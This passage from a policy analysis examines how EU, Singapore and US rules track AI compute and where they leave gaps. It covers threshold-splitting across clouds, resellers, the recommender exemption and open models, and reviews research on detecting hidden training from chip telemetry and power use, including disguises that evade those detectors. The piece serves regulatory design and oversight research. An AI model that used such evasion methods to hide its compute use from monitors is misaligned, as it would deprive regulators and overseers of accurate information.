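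The Commission would publish a list of approved services. A ministry could use it to find a cloud company, but the list would not identify the models on that company's machines. A GPU cloud that rents only to AI laboratories would have little reason to apply for approval. The proposal would also have the Commission monitor how much computing capacity the EU has. The monitoring article does not itself require companies to report anything, and an EU total would not show who uses the capacity.

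The Commission is also revising the Cybersecurity Act, which deals with security certificates for technology products and services. In its explanation of the cloud proposal, the Commission says the revision addresses supply-chain risks and makes hardware and software more trustworthy. That description does not mention a register of compute providers or a duty to name subcontractors.

### Singapore's licenses

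Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. Data centers will need a license if they need at least 10 megawatts of electrical capacity, or if their revenue from users in Singapore averages at least $100 million a year (presumably in Singapore dollars) over three years. According to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*, about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers meet at least one of these thresholds. The regulator can fine companies up to $1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

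The licenses give Singapore's government more control over how data center operators handle fires, power cuts and other failures, and over how efficiently they use energy. Changes to the Cybersecurity Act will also require most major data centers to report cyber incidents. The government hardly needs the licenses to identify data centers, because it allocates scarce capacity itself. It awarded 200 megawatts to four operators in August 2026.

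Licensing large data centers doesn't necessarily identify the companies that rent space in them. A landlord with a 30-megawatt site would need a license, but a GPU cloud that rented 3 megawatts of it might not, if most of its customers were abroad. A Singaporean company that rented out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers could also stay below both thresholds, at least if the power threshold counts only capacity in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly ran this kind of business, so licensing large data centers in Singapore might have revealed little about the company.

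## Which training and inference escapes these rules?

The easiest way to compare the rules is to apply them all to one building. Suppose landlord L's building, from the first section's hypothetical chain, is in Spain. GPU cloud N runs its machines there and has two customers. Cloud C uses them to run developer D's model for a European bank, and reseller R gives a Chinese AI laboratory access to 1,000 H100s. Suppose also that the bank's chatbot supports a critical function and handles personal data, that every company is large enough for NIS2, and that everyone answers questions truthfully.

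| Link | Who learns of it, besides the two parties | Does an authority learn of it? | Must anyone say that AI is trained or run there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and D | Nobody needs to | Financial supervisor, from the DORA register | No; the register would probably show "software as a service" |
| D and C | The bank (DORA, GDPR) | Financial supervisor; the AI Office, if it asks D | Only if the AI Office asks |
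| C and N | D and the bank (DORA, GDPR) | Financial supervisor, if the bank lists N | No |
| N and L | Probably the bank (DORA); D, if its unreleased weights are there (EU code) | Probably the financial supervisor | No |
| N and R | N's chip seller, if it asks for customers' names (remote-access rule) | BIS, if someone applies for a license or BIS asks for records | Not routinely |
| R and the laboratory | N and its chip seller, if R names its client (remote-access rule) | BIS, on the same conditions | Not routinely, though a license application would probably describe the use |
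| D and the host of its next training run | Nobody needs to | The AI Office, if it asks D | D documents how much it trained, but not where |

NIS2 also puts N and L in ENISA's registry, but lists them separately, with nothing to connect them. The other rules add little. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, but the framework doesn't have to name a host. The UK bill would put the building on Ofcom's list if it were in Britain. The US proposal of January 2024, which isn't in force, would have added the most. If N were American, R would have had to report a large enough training run by the laboratory.

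The financial supervisor and BIS could therefore each know of only one half of N's business. The supervisor is looking for outages and BIS for Chinese customers, and none of these rules requires them to share information. If the laboratory rented 700 H100s instead of 1,000, the rental would fall below the export threshold and BIS might not learn of it.

### How much training fits under the export threshold?

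The export threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is based on hardware performance, while the EU and California thresholds are based on the total number of operations in a training run. Comparing them requires assumptions about the chips' numerical precision and efficiency.

The National Law Review notes that TPP counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations, which is also the usual way to count FLOP. Dividing the threshold by the bit length therefore gives a speed in trillions of operations a second. For 16-bit training, it works out as follows:

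- 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
- Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second.
- Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so a 90-day run comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table shows how long different training runs would take on this cluster. The first row uses the common approximation that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) for each token of text.

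| Training run | FLOP | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 28 days |
| A model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 386 days |
| A model at California's threshold for frontier developers | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

These times assume the cluster never stops. Using 8-bit operations at the same utilization would halve them, so 10^25 FLOP would take 193 days. With 16-bit operations at 30% utilization, it would take 514 days.

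A restricted company that stays under the threshold with one provider therefore can't train one of today's largest models in a useful amount of time. It can train a small model from scratch in a month, or adapt an existing one in much less time. The threshold has no time limit, so over a five-year lease the cluster could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly five times the EU's figure for a single model.

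The same hardware can do much more in inference. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, at two operations per parameter, and the chips run at 10% utilization because generating text uses them less efficiently. The cluster would produce 375,000 tokens a second, enough for about 32 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day. That could serve a substantial business without a license. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the threshold as low enough to catch large inference deployments. That is true of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but a good deal of ordinary inference falls below the threshold.

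Thresholds based on training operations don't count inference, so running a finished model adds nothing to the 10^25 or 10^26 operations that bring its developer under the law, however many people use it. Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, though the share may differ at other companies. Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, now a common part of training, a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, and much of that work resembles inference at the hardware level.

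### Spreading the work over several providers

The Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated clouds. Each cloud would provide about 11.1 million TPP, and none would need a license under the new control, although the older 50% test could still apply if the laboratory used most of a data center. The laboratory would have 3,500 H100s in total. If they could train one model together at 30% utilization, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 111 days.

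It is uncertain whether they could. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, which requires connections far faster than the public internet. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, but it used its own high-speed network, and BIS would very likely treat such sites as linked.

Researchers have also developed training methods that work over slow connections. Each site trains alone for a while before the sites combine their changes. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, cut communication between eight groups of chips by a factor of 500, though on small models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. About 30 contributors supplied the machines, which were spread over three continents. By the approximation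 above, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which a single cluster at the export threshold could perform in 56 hours.

These demonstrations show that such training is possible, but INTELLECT-1 used less than a hundredth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run. They are also two or three years old, so they are a poor guide to the current limit. ChinaTalk assumes that frontier training needs large clusters and excludes those with 2,000 chips or fewer from its estimate of China's frontier training capacity. Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites, because separate sites can generate answers and send only the finished text to the site that updates the model.

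Inference is even easier to split among providers, because each copy of a model can run on a few servers without exchanging data with the other copies. A company could put one copy with each of its five cloud providers and lose very little.

The definition of "linked data centers" might cover some of this. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) warns that a distributed cloud architecture can still fall under the rule. If the laboratory's own software joins five clouds into one training run, the sites are arguably sharing resources "as a unified whole". But a license requirement depends on what the seller knows, and each cloud and its chip seller can see only 700 chips. Large training runs are technically difficult to split, so the gap is partial for them, but it is real for inference and small training runs.

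Without a threshold, BIS would have to consider every Chinese start-up that rents a server. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred license applications a year. The threshold is already low compared with guidance from May 2025, when BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. By comparison, 758 H100s need only about 1 megawatt, although the 10-megawatt figure applies to a whole site and the 1-megawatt figure to one group of customers' share. Lowering the threshold further would bring in more small customers but would not reveal whether the same company was behind several of them.

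### Intermediaries

Capacity is also hidden when it passes through a reseller or a front company. The remote-access rule formally covers this indirect access, but in practice it depends on the intermediary telling the truth.

ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres. Counting only the power that the servers draw, that is enough for roughly 55,000 H100s, or more than 70 times the export threshold. A seller would have known that Megaspeed was a large customer but could have believed that it was Singaporean.

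ChinaTalk modeled the effect of such leakage by estimating how much later Chinese companies would reach a given level of compute because of the rule. Each 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. By that ratio, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's headline. The share the rule will stop is the largest unknown in the model, accounting for about half the spread in the results, and depends on both evasion and how many licenses BIS grants.

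### Data centers inside the United States

A Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia could try to rent replacements in Virginia. The remote-access rule wouldn't stop it, because the chips in Virginia haven't been exported.

ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but a clarification may not be enough because the limit follows from what counts as an export. BIS would probably have to write a new control, and its authority to regulate renting out chips that never left the United States would be even more open to challenge than its authority over foreign data centers. The Remote Access Security Act would give such a control a stronger legal basis.

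There is a decent argument for treating American sites differently. The US government can subpoena the operator or seize the machines, which it can't easily do in Johor. The rent also goes to an American business instead of paying for more data centers abroad. But a subpoena is useful only once an investigator suspects something, and no rule requires the provider to tell the government about the customer.

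BIS's reasoning for the rule also applies to chips in Virginia. Legal 500 describes BIS as treating remote access as a form of diversion that raises the same concerns as shipping the chips to China. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model that helps with cyber-espionage, the harm to victims is the same wherever the chips are.

This is the largest gap. ChinaTalk cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis, made before the rule, that large Chinese cloud companies would lease nearly 4 gigawatts of capacity overseas by 2029. The United States is expected to have 56 gigawatts of data centers by the end of 2026, so that demand would equal about 7% of American capacity.

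American companies may still refuse the business. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026, after US officials expressed concerns and before the rule came out. Informal pressure can work on a famous company with a very large contract, but it is less likely to reach a small neocloud that rents 2,000 chips to a Delaware subsidiary.

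### Recommender systems

The case for exempting recommender systems is that stopping a Chinese retailer from recommending shoes would cost American chip companies sales, with little obvious benefit to security.

The exception is narrowly worded, but some very large customers could use it. DayOne, a data center company, runs the two largest of the Johor sites that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. According to ChinaTalk, DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-form video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Short-form video depends on recommendations, so ByteDance could truthfully claim the exception for a large amount of compute. But it also develops generative AI models, which the exception does not cover.

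Chris McGuire warned on the ChinaTalk podcast that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Even under a careful reading, a company with 100,000 H100s for recommendations could exceed the ordinary threshold by diverting less than 1% of them to generative AI, and its provider would struggle to notice.

Yet BIS learns more from the exception's required report than it does about most permitted customers. For example, a cloud that provides 700 H100s to a Chinese AI laboratory reports nothing. With the exception's reports, BIS will at least know where to look, and a false report would give it grounds to prosecute. The gap is therefore partial, and its size depends mostly on whether BIS checks the reports. ChinaTalk doubts that enforcement is assured, citing the political pressure around Nvidia.

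### Clusters that developers run for themselves

The rules on providers tend to miss a developer that owns its chips and its building, because it has no cloud provider to vet it and no customers of its own. NIS2 leaves out data centers that a company runs for its own use, and the UK bill would include them only at 10 megawatts or above.

Lighter rules for in-house data centers make sense in laws about outages. If a company's private data center fails, the company bears most of the cost, so it has every reason to prevent the failure. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI safety, where the danger is to other people. A British site below the in-house threshold can still be big enough to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

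The laws on developers fill part of this gap by covering the model instead of the machines. If the developer sells the model in the EU, the AI Office can ask how much compute it used. If it uses the model only inside the company, it may not count as a provider under the AI Act at all, and it stays outside SB 53 unless it trains with more than 10^26 operations. (A separate EU scheme on energy efficiency collects figures from data centers of 500 kilowatts or more, but these concern power and cooling, not what the machines compute.)

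Under export controls, however, a restricted company that wants to own a data center abroad needs a license for any quantity of chips. ChinaTalk reports that the US House of Representatives disclosed on November 19, 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that China gets from abroad.

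For American developers, reporting depends on where the cluster is built. If OpenAI built a cluster in Malaysia, the exporter would have to include the chips in its monthly report to BIS, but nobody would have to report the same cluster in Texas. Overall, the rules cover Chinese companies that buy chips openly, partly cover developers that sell their models, and don't cover developers that keep a model to themselves.

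### Model access instead of machines

A provider that sells the use of a model, but not access to its machines, would have escaped the 2024 proposal, which covered infrastructure, and would escape the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act. The remote-access rule is broader because BIS also counts compute that a permitted customer uses to provide models to a restricted company.

Someone who only has access to a model can do less with it than someone who controls the machines, because the provider sees each request and can refuse it. A customer who rents bare machines can run anything on them. A rule on all model access would also cover much of the software industry.

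A threshold on computing power will almost never reveal a customer that is distilling a model, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Generating those answers takes very little of the provider's hardware. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster at the export threshold would need less than eight hours to generate ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The developer of the better model is more likely to notice, because it can see an unusual pattern of questions. ChinaTalk names distillation as one reason why Chinese models may be closer to American ones than the difference in compute suggests.

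Sales of finished models can also escape the rules, because the remote-access rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Suppose a Japanese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, trains a model for its own use and ends the lease. A year later, it sells a copy of the weights to a Chinese carmaker. Neither the data center nor its chip seller had reason to expect the sale, and by then there is no compute left to license. The carmaker can run the model on whatever chips it has in China.

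The gap is partial because the rule covers more than IaaS. But the rule is based on how much hardware a customer uses, which is a poor measure of what the customer gains from a model.

### Chips outside US jurisdiction

BIS's authority extends to many chips that have never been in the United States, so a data center in Thailand can't escape the rule by buying its servers in Taiwan. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so it covers chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology. A&O Shearman explains that BIS kept this scope so that such chips stay within its jurisdiction when a manufacturer builds them into foreign products.

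The rule also limits the ability of factories outside China to certify for themselves that a customer's advanced chip does not need a license, a route that Chinese chip designers had used. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers.

That leaves chips that China makes for itself. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend AI chips probably involved a breach of US export rules, and that companies using them anywhere risked penalties. Chinese data centers are still unlikely to ask BIS for permission to use them.

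ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI compute through remote access. The rented share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when counting only compute that can train the most advanced models, because domestic chips tend to be in smaller clusters. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and they have changed a great deal. In April 2026, it estimated that more than a third of all compute was rented, and the reports that IAPS used put rented capacity at 670,000 H100-equivalents.

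Some of the remaining compute consists of American chips still under BIS's jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions Nvidia B300s, among the company's most advanced chips, in a data center used by China Telecom. That jurisdiction did not help BIS see where the chips were going.

American rules can't close this gap, because the United States has no practical way to demand reports from a company that doesn't need anything the US controls. The country where the chips are located can do more. NIS2, for example, applies to a cloud company in Spain regardless of who made its chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia includes Chinese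 chips, its government could learn about clusters that BIS can't regulate, although import figures wouldn't show who rents them.

### Openly released models

When a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can host the model, and the developer loses track of who runs it. At that point, the EU's code of practice ends the duty to protect the weights and to record their locations.

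The hosts have few duties of their own. A host that sells access to the model probably has to register as a cloud provider under NIS2, but without having to name the model. A host that runs the model only for its own staff may not have to register at all. The AI Act's duties for model providers apply to a host only if it modifies the model. A bank that uses the model through a supplier may learn the host's name from the checks the bank makes under DORA and GDPR, as it would with any other software.

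Guarding weights that are already public has little point, and requiring a student who runs a small model on a laptop to register would be absurd and hard to enforce. These objections are weaker for large hosts. ChinaTalk points out that deploying even a stolen or distilled model at scale takes compute. The same is true of a freely available model. A service that answers 32 million questions a day needs hundreds of chips, a power supply and probably rented space, so it is much easier to find than a laptop.

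This gap exists for inference, and it would matter most if someone discovered a dangerous flaw in a popular open model. The European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but every downloaded copy would keep working. To stop the largest services, the Commission would first have to find out which cloud companies were running it, and Article 91 wouldn't let it ask them directly.

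## What could compute providers report, and at what cost?

The company that runs the machines could answer many of the questions these rules leave open, because it already records which customer uses which chips and for how long. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers in AI regulation. Providers would secure their customers' models against theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and enforce the rules by refusing or cutting off customers who break them.

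Providers already keep most of the necessary records for billing. Their security can stop opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues consider it almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. A provider can close a customer's account at any time, but it can't block a particular model, because it can't tell which model is running without reading the customer's code or data. If the European Commission ordered the withdrawal of a dangerous open model, a provider would have to ask its customers whether they were running it.

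### What providers can see without reading the content

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that providers hold, or could collect, by what it shows and how easily a customer could falsify it. In simplified form:

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly, because the provider bills for them |
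| Power use, traffic between machines | Which machines work together, and probably on what type of job | Partly, by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and training settings | What the job is | The provider normally can't see these |

Interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 found that providers often already collect the measurements in the middle rows to improve their service.

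A provider can roughly estimate the size of a customer's workload from the bill alone, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting". If a customer rents 33,000 H100s for 90 days, and the chips do 16-bit training at 40% of their maximum speed, they perform about 10^26 operations. This is an upper limit for any single model, because the bill would be the same if the customer had trained twenty smaller models or left half the chips idle. Counters on the chips can narrow the estimate by measuring how much work the chips did.

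Heim and colleagues also propose that providers track how fast customers use compute. A customer could stay below a limit on total operations at each provider by training a model halfway at one and finishing at another. But it would still need enough hardware at each to complete a run of that size in a reasonable time, and the provider can see how much hardware it uses.

Traffic patterns give some indication of the type of job. Chips training a large model exchange a lot of data with each other and very little with the internet, while a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers.

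### Can a provider tell training from inference?

In 2024 the evidence was thin. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers, programs that sort jobs using measurements of each job, that could distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if every mistake led to a report to a regulator. They also cautioned that researchers had produced most of the test data themselves under controlled conditions.

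*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a way to tell training from inference using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. The readings were taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a job was training. It works partly because training includes an extra step, in which the computer works out how to adjust the model. That step takes about twice as much computation as running the model, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

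The classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. If undeclared training is rare, most of the jobs it flags will be false alarms. In a cloud running 10,000 jobs, ten of them undeclared training, the classifier would probably find all ten but also flag about 306 innocent jobs. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by first checking which customers rent enough chips to matter. If only 50 innocent customers do, the provider should expect one or two false alarms.

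Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds, they developed 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. It averaged 95.2% accuracy against disguises it had not seen before, or 92.2% including disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier. Against those alone, it caught only 43–87%.

Jobs spread over several chips were much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging because all large training runs use many chips, but the experiments used at most eight at a time. The types of training listed for the experiments also do not include reinforcement learning, which looks more like inference than ordinary training does.

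A classifier can be reliable only if its readings are accurate. A cloud company checking a customer can trust the readings if it controls the software on its machines. If it rents out "bare metal" machines, on which the customer controls all the software, the customer may be able to interfere with the readings. A government checking the cloud company has a worse problem, because the company could send it readings from a different job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that in that case their results depend on tamper-resistant hardware.

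An inspector could avoid this by measuring the electricity from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models the classifier had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98%.

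This is good evidence about one chip. To cover a large data center this way, an inspector would need physical access to thousands of chips or would have to check a sample.

A meter on the whole building would be far more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from a building's power use. Chips training one model all compute, then all exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The method follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator didn't disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise in the paper escaped detection in 13% of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way needed roughly two to nearly four times as much compute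 to get the same result.

But Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power data and chose the inference figures themselves. Their method also detects training only by the rhythm of its power use, so anything else with a similar cycle would trigger it.

For now, these methods seem good enough to justify asking questions but not imposing a penalty. Heim and colleagues suggest using classifiers in roughly this way. A large customer would declare what it planned to do, the provider would compare the declaration with its measurements, and a person would follow up on any mismatch. The measurements could not show whether the model was dangerous or who was behind the customer.

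### The customer-check scheme of 2023

Egan and Heim focused on who the customer is. They wanted American providers to check any customer whose total use reached the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4. Such a training run cost an estimated $50 million at the time, so the checks would have covered only a handful of models.

The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. If the customer reached 100% without passing the checks, the provider would have to stop serving it. To pass the checks, the customer would have to identify its directors and beneficial owners and explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for.

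The provider would have kept most of these records and reported only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. A customer could match it by, for example, being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern or being unable to explain where its money came from. Requesting far more compute than the best current models needed could also count, so a respectable American laboratory might have been reported only because it was ahead of its competitors.

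A fixed threshold of this kind becomes outdated quickly. Egan and Heim expected the compute used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which would multiply it by 8 to 64 in three years, so they wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run. Their total use may be two to four times what the finished model took, so some customers would reach the threshold without training a model that large.

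Under the scheme, a provider would investigate "sublessors" of its compute "where relevant", but Egan and Heim do not specify when this is relevant or how far the investigation should go. In the hypothetical chain from the first section, GPU cloud N would check reseller R but might not ask about the foreign laboratory.

To catch customers who split their work among providers, the providers would share information about their customers. Competitors that exchange customer lists risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim suggest getting official guidance and using "private set intersection", a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Their scheme doesn't cover inference, though they thought a later policy might.

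### What approved data centers had to disclose

BIS had already tried a form of broad disclosure through its Data Center Validated End User program, in which foreign data centers told the government about their customers in return for easier access to chips. The rule creating the program appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on October 2. The program was open to data centers in countries where advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. Once BIS approved a data center, exporters could ship chips to it without applying for a license each time.

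An applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this or there were other exceptional circumstances;
- an account of its dealings with companies on US blacklists;
- a description of its network and its service providers;
- a plan for keeping prohibited suppliers and technology out of its supply chain;
- an explanation of how much compute its various end uses required.

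An applicant also had to describe its security in detail, including how it controlled employees' and tenants' access. Approved data centers had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report to BIS twice a year. BIS could require them to promise not to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies or countries of concern. The host country's government also had to give assurances.

This would have given BIS much more information than the remote-access rule does, since under that rule the chip seller keeps most of the information on file. The data center had a good reason to cooperate, and BIS could withhold approval if it didn't. N's customer list would have included cloud C and reseller R, but not necessarily developer D or the laboratory, because the published requirements do not mention customers' customers. A data center that could get its chips another way also had no need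 to apply.

BIS abolished the program in November 2026. It can still ask license applicants similar questions, but only about transactions that require a license.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Cloud companies sell privacy as part of the service. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. All three also offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware isolates data even while the chip is processing it, so that the cloud company can't see it.

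A provider can keep these promises while reporting how many chips a customer rents, but not if it has to find out what a model can do. Lu criticizes the January 2024 US proposal on this point because the duty to report depended partly on whether a model could help hackers, and BIS had not explained who would decide that or how.

Usage figures can be sensitive too. If a competitor learned that a laboratory had started a training run twice as large as its last one, it could guess roughly when to expect the next model. The usual reply is that the reports would go to a government, not to the public. Heim and colleagues would go further and let providers keep most of their data and report it only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

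That may not satisfy a foreign customer who worries about the government itself. Heim and colleagues explain such distrust by noting that in 2022 the United States used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts.

Confidential computing might eventually help with this too. A customer could use the sealed hardware to prove a single fact, such as not having trained on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

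### Could a report be compelled speech?

In the United States, a reporting duty could also face objections under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Lu argues that a duty to report objective figures, such as the processing power used or how long training took, is probably permissible, but is more doubtful about requiring subjective assessments. Lu thinks a law that forced providers to write tools for decrypting customers' data would probably be unconstitutional, because writing code is a form of expression.

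Customers might object under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Lu thinks customers have a weaker claim to privacy over usage figures, which the provider already has, than over data they have encrypted. A provider that monitors its customers only because the government wants it to may count as the government's agent, which would help a customer who challenged the monitoring. A report that uses measurements the provider already takes to maintain its machines should therefore be legally safer than one that requires new surveillance.

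This is one author's analysis, not a court ruling, but it suggests how to write a cautious rule. The provider would report the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates and perhaps the measured operations. A classifier's output is harder to categorize, because "this is probably training" is part measurement and part opinion. A rule could avoid this problem by having the customer declare the purpose and the provider pass on the declaration and its own figures without judging them.

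### Who would pay, and who would leave?

Customer checks can be expensive for banks, which have to check nearly everyone. According to Egan and Heim, financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274.1 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. Egan and Heim expected their own scheme to be cheap because it would cover few customers, most of whom buy from very large companies.

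The 2024 proposal was much closer to the banking model, because it would have made providers check every foreign customer. ITIF thought the proposal's methods would not work well, and Heim and colleagues cite similar criticism from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Critics said such checks would do little against hackers, harm privacy and make American clouds less competitive. These objections are much weaker against a rule that covers only a few hundred large customers.

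Heim and colleagues worry that new duties would keep small providers out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers. If a thorough check cost $200,000 (an invented figure), it would equal 0.4% of a $50 million training run but 20% of a $1 million contract. It makes more sense to exempt small contracts, whoever the provider is, than to exempt small providers, because anyone with something to hide would rent from an exempt provider. Giving small providers free standard tools, as Heim and colleagues recommend, would also help.

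Customers may also move to countries that require less disclosure. Heim and colleagues take this risk seriously and compare it to companies moving to Ireland for its low taxes. They suggest that if a customer's government is a close US ally, providers could report to that government, which would then share some of the information with the United States. This might also reduce conflicts with European privacy law, which has already ended two agreements on sending data across the Atlantic.

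A harsher option is to sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar rules. The remote-access rule already works a little like this, since it uses access to chips to influence foreign data centers. This option would become less effective as other countries' chips improved, and Heim and colleagues admit that it could seriously damage the American chip industry. Nobody seems to know how many customers would leave, and Heim and colleagues list this among the questions that need research.

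Finally, someone has to enforce the duty to report. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did little to enforce the rule and few banks complied. Egan and Heim recount that reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Enforcement may be harder for compute, because a developer and its provider can be the same company, or close partners who both profit from fast progress. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or even direct inspections in such cases. An outside power meter would be particularly useful here, because its readings don't depend on the operator's honesty.

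### Which company in the chain should report?

None of these proposals fully settles who should report when several companies handle the same job. Suppose N owns 4,000 H100s. It rents 3,000 to C, which uses them for D, and 1,000 to R. R rents 600 to the foreign laboratory and the other 400 to a customer it does not want to disclose.

| Who must report | What the regulator learns | What can go wrong |
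|---|---|---|
| The chip owner | N supplies 3,000 chips to C and 1,000 to R | D, the laboratory and the unnamed customer are missing |
| Whoever has the contract with the final customer | C names D, and R names the laboratory | Nobody notices the other 400 chips |
| Every link | All of the above, and that R has not accounted for 400 chips | The same chips appear in several reports |

The chip owner is the easiest to find, because chip sellers have records of their sales. It would also have to report clusters it uses only for itself, which rules on customers don't cover. But it may know very little about what happens on the machines. If an investment fund buys the chips and leases them to N, the fund can name only N.

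The company that deals with the final customer is best placed to know who the customer is and what it wants. Making that company solely responsible for reporting also avoids duplicate reports. But a dishonest reseller could hide a customer by not reporting it, and the regulator might not even know that the reseller existed.

If every company in the supply chain reports, the regulator can compare the reports. If R obtained 1,000 chips but accounted for only 600, the regulator can ask about the other 400. R could still invent a customer, but that customer would have to pass an identity check.

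Duplicate reports are a nuisance but fairly easy to handle. N and R would both report the laboratory's 600 chips, and a regulator that simply added the two reports would count 1,200. N could give each block of chips a reference number, which R would repeat in its own report, and the regulator would count each number once. DORA's registers already use standard company codes for a similar reason.

The best arrangement is probably for every company in the chain to send a short report directly to the regulator, listing its supplier, its customer, the number of chips, the dates and the reference number. R would then not have to show its client list to N. Only the company that deals with the final customer would add the purpose. Landlord L could be exempt, since it rents out a building and not compute. If R were abroad, the law could require N to make reporting a condition of R's contract, much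 as the 2024 proposal did with customer checks.

A threshold based on the number of chips would also cover inference and would not require a classifier. With a threshold of 500 H100s, a laboratory that rented 700 from each of five clouds would appear in five reports under one company code, and the regulator could add up the chips to get 3,500. But a weather forecasting company that rented 600 chips for a month would also appear, even though it trained no language model and posed no danger.
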